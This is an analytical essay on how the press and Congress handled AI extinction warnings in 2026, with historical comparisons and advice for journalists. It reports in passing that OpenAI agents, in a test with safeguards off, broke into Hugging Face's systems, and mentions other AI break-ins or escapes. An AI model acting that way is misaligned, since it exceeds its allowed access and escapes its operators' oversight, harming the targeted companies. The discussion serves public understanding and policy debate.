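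The draft's effect on consumer protections depends on its wording. Tech Times' headline refers to "consumer protections", but its summary describes a freeze on state laws on AI *development*, which is narrower. A law about how a company trains its models is different from one about how a landlord uses them to choose tenants. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws in more detail than most news stories do.

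The record so far gives the hypothesis little support. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Congress legislated on an ordinary harm while its bills on catastrophe stalled. In one week of September, the only AI-related bill known to have passed the House was about electricity costs.

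Groups that work on ordinary harms also used the attention to call for regulation. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed a letter to the Senate alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published on 16 September, they called for binding safety standards and told senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They also mentioned safety requirements for children's chatbots. The groups look more like allies than competitors for attention, though they may disagree once Congress has to choose what to put in a bill.

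### Rules that favour large companies

Frightened legislators may ask the companies that understand the technology for help, and those companies may write rules that suit themselves. Critics usually expect such rules to keep out small rivals by requiring licences and paperwork. Solender mentions a new congressional caucus whose founders want small AI businesses to have a place in the debate, which suggests some lawmakers share the concern.

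The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit that prediction well. The duties it imposes on developers grow with their size, and one of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said it focused on only a handful of companies. SB 1047 also targeted the largest models, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

Big companies may be more tempted by a weak federal law that replaces stronger state ones. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Commerce would be the only department that could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. TechCrunch doubted that this condition would keep the money from influencing the evaluation.

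Each of these terms has a reasonable defence, though readers should know that Anthropic wrote them. After the summer's export controls, a company might well want a judge to review any order to shut down its products. Companies in other industries pay their auditors, and Anthropic has supported some state safety laws, including two in California. Its draft would also give the government a power over AI models that Congress has never clearly granted.

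Coverage of the warnings probably made this lobbying easier, and Lehane said that OpenAI intended to use the open "window". But the coverage didn't create the lobbying, as Anthropic had been promoting the proposals in its draft since June.

### Backlash

Extreme predictions may make some lawmakers less willing to listen. Solender quoted the senior Democrat on one committee, who asked not to be named, as saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who bring such predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But the lawmaker accepted that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly because it would save the lawmaker's staff the work.

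Opponents of regulation can also dismiss warnings as fear-mongering. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable rules. Two days after Coxon's post, the conservative site Townhall filed Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, under "AI fearmongering". Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, used the same word to summarise Trump's view, though the word may be the reporter's rather than Trump's.

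The label is useful because it describes the speaker's purpose without addressing whether the danger exists. Vague warnings make the label easier to apply. Forlini complained that Coxon gave no documents or specific examples and proposed no legislation, so regulators had little to act on.

However, these reactions are a backlash only if the warnings changed somebody's mind. Trump had been dismantling AI regulation since early 2025, and Sacks made his accusation eleven months before Coxon resigned. Both would probably have opposed new rules even if the press had covered the subject calmly. The anonymous Democrat's remark is better evidence of a backlash because it describes a lawmaker's reaction to extreme predictions in general, but it comes from one person.

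There was also some movement toward regulation. Thune supported guardrails on the day that Trump called the danger a hoax, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, joined the SAFE AI Act in November. Even Londono of the Cato Institute, who criticised Congress's appetite for "heavy-handed" rules, argued for light regulation that dealt with the core concerns, which suggests that the campaign had not badly discredited itself.

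### The danger of staying calm

These four risks all come from coverage that is too alarming, but coverage can also be too reassuring. In early 2020, several news outlets told readers that flu was a bigger threat to them than the new coronavirus. That was true for most readers at the time, but it was a poor guide to the following month. Similarly, if an AI system could cause a catastrophe, news outlets that waited for proof might report the danger accurately but too late to help prevent it.

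Public alarm sometimes gets a law passed. In 1962 a bill to strengthen American drug regulation was struggling in Congress. Then newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. The stories were accurate and frightened people, and Congress passed the law within three months.

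But legislators acted on thalidomide after babies had already been harmed. Solender observes that Congress cooperates across party lines mostly after a crisis, and lists laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Legislators seldom act before a disaster, but they would have to do so to prevent extinction, since no one could pass a law afterward. This is the best argument for accepting some exaggeration, or at least some loud coverage, to get them to respond.

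The argument applies to any disaster that somebody can describe, so it doesn't help a legislature decide which warnings to act on. Strict rules can also cause deaths, for example by delaying a medical use of AI. And a Congress that can't pass a bill after months of negotiation may need an agreement about state laws more than it needs more fear.

Coverage can also be prominent without being false. Reporters didn't have to present a possible harm as certain to put thalidomide on the front page. An accurate report that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems is alarming enough, and a senator who opposes regulation will have more trouble dismissing it than an exaggerated one.

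### Evidence that would help to decide

The easiest test would compare August 2026, when Congress had only the Hugging Face incident to respond to, with September, when it also had a famous resignation. A researcher could count lawmakers' statements about AI day by day, note which mentioned the incident, the warnings or a particular broadcast, and check whether members who had ignored the incident spoke up only after 8 September. That would show how much the warnings added, but not whether lawmakers were responding to the news coverage or to the original post.

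The Senate drafts are the best evidence of whether catastrophe coverage leads to hurried or narrow rules. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text when Coxon posted. If versions from before and after that week become public, readers can compare them to see whether negotiators added provisions on extinction risk, removed other provisions, or changed nothing.

Other questions need more time:

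- To test for neglect, researchers could compare the hearings and votes that committees gave to fraud, discrimination and child safety before and after each wave of warnings.
- SB 53 is already in force, so economists could measure what it costs developers of different sizes. It would also help to know which companies asked for which clauses.
- Lawmakers who called the warnings a hoax or an exaggeration in September will probably have to vote on AI bills in 2027. If they reject even modest rules that they had previously supported, that would be evidence of a backlash. If they had always opposed such rules, it would not.

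The harm from under-reaction is the hardest to measure, because no one can observe a disaster that a law prevented. Smaller incidents provide partial evidence. Investigators could check whether the FRONTIER Act or the stalled Senate bill would have prevented each break-in or escape since the summer of 2026, or revealed it sooner. If the bills would often have helped and the incidents are getting worse, the delay is already doing harm. If the bills would have made no difference, louder coverage in support of them would not have made anyone safer.

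## How to report a catastrophe that has not happened

Reporters have covered predicted catastrophes before. At least four times since 1945, scientists have warned the public that their own field could kill huge numbers of people. The press handled each warning differently, and some warnings held up better than others.

### Scientists who warned about their own fields

The atomic scientists had the easiest case to make, because the bomb had already destroyed two cities. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), "conscience-stricken alumni" of the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago in 1945. They argued that other countries would soon have the bomb and that only international control could prevent an atomic war. Newspapers and magazines covered their arguments widely, and their 1946 book of essays, *One World or None*, became a bestseller.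 The earliest coverage had been less independent. William Laurence of the New York Times, who wrote many of the first stories about the bomb, had also worked for the War Department, and in September 1945 he repeated the army's denials that radiation was killing people in Hiroshima. Congress put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946, but talks on international control failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Many of the scientists had thought another country could build one in about five years, while Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, had suggested it might take 20.

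In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics, but said that nobody had demonstrated the risk. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter precautions for experiments that were likely to be more dangerous. More than a dozen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended, so they heard the whole argument before writing about it. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American medical research, turned the recommendations into rules. Coverage became more excited that summer, when the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop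 the research at Harvard and talked about monsters. The feared epidemics never came, and officials began to relax the rules in 1978 as laboratories gathered more evidence that most of the work was safe.

The warning about nuclear winter reached the public before most scientists could check it. On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of Parade, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers, that smoke from burning cities could darken and freeze the earth after a nuclear war. *Science* published the supporting paper almost eight weeks later, along with one by biologists who wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had run a more detailed climate model and found much milder cooling, though still enough to damage harvests. Opponents of arms control took the revision as proof that Sagan had been scaremongering.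 Climate modellers have since revived much of the original concern, so the newspapers that dismissed nuclear winter in the late 1980s also reached their conclusion too early.

The fourth case is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to study their effects. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. He told a reporter for *Science* that it was probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. In January 2012 the *New York Times* ran an editorial headed "An Engineered Doomsday". Fouchier later explained that the ferrets infected through the air had survived, which few readers of the first stories would have guessed. An American advisory board asked him and a second team to withhold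 details of their work, then changed its mind. After other scientists campaigned against such experiments, the American government stopped funding them from 2014 to 2017.

These cases give little reason to assume that scientists who warn about their own work must be right, and no reason to dismiss them. Reporters did best at Asilomar, where they had several days to listen and the scientists had a specific proposal that others could criticise. The organisers of the 2023 AI extinction statement left out specific proposals. Hendrycks told the New York Times, in a remark quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". That may be true, but without proposals reporters had little to examine except the signatures.

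Hendrycks told CNN (2023) that the statement was "reminiscent of atomic scientists issuing warnings". The comparison is imperfect because nobody in 1945 could doubt that atomic bombs worked. But John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told Columbia Journalism Review that scientists still disagreed about whether superintelligent AI would ever exist.

AI differs from all four cases in who employs the people who build it. The Manhattan Project belonged to the American government. Berg and Fouchier worked at public or academic institutions and depended on grants, so officials could slow the research by changing the terms of the grants. Most people who build the leading AI systems work for companies that raise their own money, so a government that wants to stop them has to pass a law or use an existing power, such as export controls. The employees often own shares in the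 company, the company owns the results of the most important tests, and a contract may limit what someone can say after leaving. The atomic scientists also had to keep secrets, but they had no financial stake in the bomb. Journalists who interview AI builders therefore need to ask them what they are not allowed to discuss, as well as what they fear.

### The climate mistake

A newsroom can also fail by treating a well-supported warning as one side of an argument. The usual example is climate change, and the best-known evidence comes from Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. They searched four leading American newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post) for news stories that mentioned global warming between 1988 and 2002. They found 3,543, took every sixth one, and ended up with 636. They coded how each story treated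 the questions of whether people contribute to warming and what governments should do about it.

The first subject came up in 340 of the stories.

| How the story treated the human contribution to warming | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human causes and purely natural ones | 53% |
| Gave both views but emphasised human causes | 35% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubt about human causes | 6% |
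| Gave only the case for human causes | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff judged that the 35% came closest to what scientists thought. The 53% were falsely balanced because they gave two positions equal space when the evidence for them was unequal. When covering what to do, 78% of 367 stories gave similar attention to cautious and urgent proposals.

The second figure is weaker evidence of bias than the first. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was real but objected that the study confused scientific findings with views about what people ought to do. Whether to make emissions cuts compulsory is partly a political question, so readers should hear several answers. The standard for the first figure is also debatable in the early years. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the evidence for governments, was certain that emissions would warm the planet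 but said that the warming seen so far could still be largely natural. A reporter who gave both explanations for that warming in 1990 was not obviously wrong. By 2001 the panel attributed most of the recent warming to people, so the same story would have misled readers.

To remedy this, researchers usually recommend weight-of-evidence reporting, an idea associated with Sharon Dunwoody, who studied science journalism at the University of Wisconsin. The reporter may still quote a dissenter but also tells readers how the evidence and expert opinion are distributed. Patrice Kohl and colleagues found in a 2016 experiment that this reduced some of the false uncertainty readers felt after seeing two unequally supported claims side by side. Derek Koehler's experiments, published the same year, suggest that a sentence about the consensus may not undo the effect of two equally vivid quotations. He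 told people how many experts were on each side of a question. When he also showed them one comment from each side, they became worse at telling lopsided questions from closely divided ones.

Weight-of-evidence reporting gives a less tidy result for AI. In surveys, many researchers give extinction a small probability, some give it a large one, and some give it none, so there is neither a near-consensus nor an even split. A story that quotes Hinton and LeCun isn't false balance in the climate sense, because both positions have support among experts, but it leaves out the large group in between. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points to a convenient source for a better summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is and important gaps in the evidence.

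Inkstain's point that journalists should not treat every aspect of climate change alike is also useful for AI catastrophe claims, which usually have several parts. No one seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Experts disagree much more about whether a far more capable system would resist human control, and nobody has observed the final step, in which it kills everyone. A reporter can be confident about the first part and tentative about the last in the same story.

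### Is the press repeating the climate mistake?

In December 2024 Hashim published *The media reckons with AGI* on Nieman Lab, a website about the future of journalism. He compared the press's treatment of AI with its treatment of the climate scientist James Hansen, who warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988. He wrote that most journalists responded to talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks, with "an eyeroll and a scoff". He asked newsrooms to stop calling such talk a marketing stunt, to spend far more on covering AI, and to examine what a world with AGI would mean for policing, war and inequality. Hashim was then grants director at Tarbell, which funds the kind of coverage he was recommending, and the essay's closing note disclosed this.

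His history needs a correction. Boykoff and Boykoff found that in 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution to warming, much as scientists did. Balanced accounts took over in 1990, once politicians had become the most quoted sources and a small group of sceptics had become prominent. Industry opponents of climate policy later tried to widen the doubt. A plan that leaked in 1998 proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and measuring success partly by the share of news articles that questioned climate science. The press failed less by ignoring Hansen than by letting an organised campaign make the science look more disputed than it was. If AI follows that pattern, lobbying will threaten good coverage more than newsrooms' initial scepticism does. Lobbyists are already at work on AI, though in this case both sides have money.

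Critics of the comparison reply that climate scientists had measurements. By 1988 they had more than a century of thermometer records, 30 years of direct carbon dioxide readings, and an even older explanation based on physics. There is no comparable record for extinction by AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely and adds that even the possibility of superintelligence is "far from a consensus view" among AI researchers, but it accepts that people could cause massive death by misusing less advanced AI. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* objected to ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, arguing that problems such as voice-cloning scams and biased loan decisions are serious but "hardly cataclysmic". That is a fair description of those problems, but it doesn't answer a warning about future systems.

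Measurements of the risk are lacking because, as *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out, even indirect evidence typically requires someone to build powerful AI, which increases the risk if it exists. Scientists studying nuclear winter had a similar difficulty, but they could measure the smoke from forest fires and the cooling after volcanic eruptions. A newspaper that waits for the kind of evidence climate scientists have may have to wait until someone is already building powerful AI. That is a reason to cover the warning early, though the lack of evidence doesn't support the warning itself.

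Consensus may also be easier to build than it looks. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025; NeurIPS is a leading AI conference) acknowledges "immense disagreement" among experts, but notes that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC brought them together through years of work. It suggests starting with questions that people with opposite forecasts can agree on, such as how to measure the added risk from releasing a model openly.

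Hashim's complaint about eye-rolling is more justified now, because AI has improved so much that "sci-fi fantasy" is no longer a serious response to forecasts about its abilities. But progress towards AGI is a separate subject from the probability of extinction. The climate comparison supports giving both more reporters and more space, but it supports confident wording only for claims with enough evidence behind them, which claims about extinction do not yet have.

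### Advice for journalists

The most detailed advice predates the current wave of warnings. In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) grouped common errors under four headings: misleading comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, uncritical use of sources with something to sell, and failure to mention limitations. They explain in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that they drew the list from more than 50 stories in the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat.

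Much of the list also applies to catastrophe coverage. Kapoor and Narayanan advise against illustrating stories about software with humanoid robots, quoting a performance figure without the conditions behind it, and leaving the main limitation until the end. But they were mostly worried about reporters who made AI sound too good, and some of their rules work poorly when the question is whether AI is dangerous.

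The first pitfall is to write as if an AI system acts on its own, without people supervising it, or soon could. The advice to avoid this was sound in 2022, but a reporter who followed it literally in 2026 could not have described the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule is still useful for keeping the people in charge in the story. Ball complains that news reports said the OpenAI model had "gone rogue", and that an outside report commissioned by OpenAI described its agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" with their own "workstreams". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich observed that nobody described the corporations as the investigators responsible for the experiment. A reporter can include both the company and its agents by writing that OpenAI ran a test and its agents broke into another company's systems.

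The list also shows how hard it is to set rules for forecasts. As an example of an unjustified claim about progress, Kapoor and Narayanan picked a 2021 New York Times sentence predicting that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". They objected that the article offered no evidence. That is still a good objection, even though the forecast came true when OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after they published the checklist. An editor who cut every such sentence would have left readers less prepared for what followed.

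News agencies give shorter guidance. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, who discussed the agency's stylebook chapter on AI with the Reuters Institute, recommended that reporters ask how a system works, where people use it, how well it performs, who regulates it, who profits and whom it may harm. These questions suit a product that a hospital or police force has bought. Nobody can say how well a superintelligence performs, but reporters can still ask who would profit from building it and who would regulate it.

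Davila Montenegro, a physicist who wrote specifically about catastrophe claims, wants the opening paragraphs of an alarming story to say whether the evidence is a laboratory result, an expert's forecast or a hypothetical scenario. He also asks editors to keep words such as "could" in the headline, and to disclose a source's interests without treating them as proof of insincerity. He rightly distinguishes predicting that AI will have dangerous abilities by 2030 from predicting that companies will deploy it, that it will defeat every safeguard and that it will kill everyone by then. Each of these claims needs its own argument, and a trend on a software test is only part of the argument for the first.

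Reporters on a deadline can get help from science media centres, which collect comments from scientists and send them to newsrooms, often within hours. The first, which opened in London in 2002, issued reactions to the 2023 extinction statement. These centres make it easier to quote someone other than the person who gave the warning, and a few quick comments might have stopped the drone story before it spread. But the comments are not a representative sample of the field, because they come from scientists who are known to the centre and answer that day. Critics also worry that reporters will paste in the quotations instead of doing their own reporting. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher, described a similar habit in coverage of AI companies. In a guide summarised by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, she said reporters tend to pick "whatever the author or the model producer has said".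 Reporters can do this with a company's warnings as well as its advertising.

No published study appears to have tested whether any of this advice improves coverage of AI catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan showed that the errors occur, but not that their checklist prevents them. The teaching handbook *Reporting Artificial Intelligence* reprints the list, so it has reached at least some classrooms. The experiments on weight-of-evidence reporting come closest to a trial, but they used questions on which experts largely agreed. Researchers could test the advice directly and cheaply by giving some readers an ordinary story and others a story that follows the advice, then asking both groups what the scientist had claimed, how sure the scientist was and what the evidence was.

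### AFP's explainer as an example

On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation, AFP published an explainer of about 600 words that Geo News carried as "Doomsday tech: Could AI really kill us all?" It covers the worst case, why AI companies don't stop, how much is hype and what regulation would take. It is a good test of the advice because it isn't especially careless, but it also wasn't written by a specialist with weeks to work on it.

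AFP separates present from future systems clearly and early. Russell describes an out-of-control AI that spreads new pathogens or tricks people into nuclear war, and AFP soon adds his qualifications that he means future systems and that misuse is the nearer danger. The article is weaker on how a future system would kill. Russell suggests it might remove oxygen from the atmosphere, then compares people to chimpanzees, who could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. The comparison explains why he can't list every method, but it also makes the claim impossible to check, which AFP doesn't point out.

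AFP covers interests fairly but in general terms. It mentions the companies' planned share sales and summarises both the sales-pitch argument and the distraction hypothesis, but names none of the critics who make them. It mentions that Coxon had worked at both companies but not for how long. Bode heavily emphasised Coxon's four months at Anthropic, and AFP could have given that figure alongside the longer period at OpenAI and let readers decide.

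AFP gives Hubinger's percentage estimate with its outcome and ten-year period, then quotes Abbass's judgement that such numbers are unscientific. The article doesn't explain why they are unscientific or how Hubinger reached his. It also omits the surveys, so readers hear from one alarmed professor and one calmer one but can't tell where other researchers stand. Its first answer begins by stating that "AI experts have long described the threat as critical", which many AI experts would dispute. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published two days earlier, did slightly better. It said that no scientific method can determine the odds, and explained that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control.

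AFP reports several proposed remedies, which many stories about the warnings left out. Russell wants licences, Abbass wants "agile" regulation, and more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, asked Washington in July to support a coordinated slowdown. AFP also reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks in August. AFP doesn't say what a licence would require or mention the bills already in Congress. This omission matters less because Geo News linked to a separate report on lawmakers' calls for new rules.

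The most serious omission concerns the only real incident in the article. AFP says that OpenAI technology "operating outside human supervision" hacked into Hugging Face, but leaves out that this happened during a test, with safeguards switched off and a route to the internet left open. Ball, relying on Melanie Mitchell, adds that the operators could have shut the model down at any time if they had been paying attention. These details make the model seem easier to stop and the company more careless, which might lead a reader to favour rules on how companies run tests over rules on superintelligence.

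Geo News added a photograph of a robot at an exhibition in New Delhi, which is the second pitfall on Kapoor and Narayanan's list.

### Questions for a reporter or reader

A few questions would have caught most of these gaps:

- Is the story about something that happened, a test, a forecast or a scenario?
- Would people or an AI system cause the deaths, and does the evidence concern that route?
- Which step between today's systems and the catastrophe has nobody observed?
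- What do other experts on that step think, including those who aren't at either extreme?
- What does the source stand to gain or lose, and is there anything the source can't discuss?
- What does the source want done, and has anyone proposed it in a form that others can read?
- What would change the source's mind, and by when?

Television interviewers need such questions most, because they have to think of them on the spot. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had. It would have been more useful to ask what would have to happen for a break-in at a website to lead to human extinction.

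On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade "not unreasonable". According to Ball, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked Hinton why he now accepted roughly the same figure for ten years that he had earlier given for thirty.
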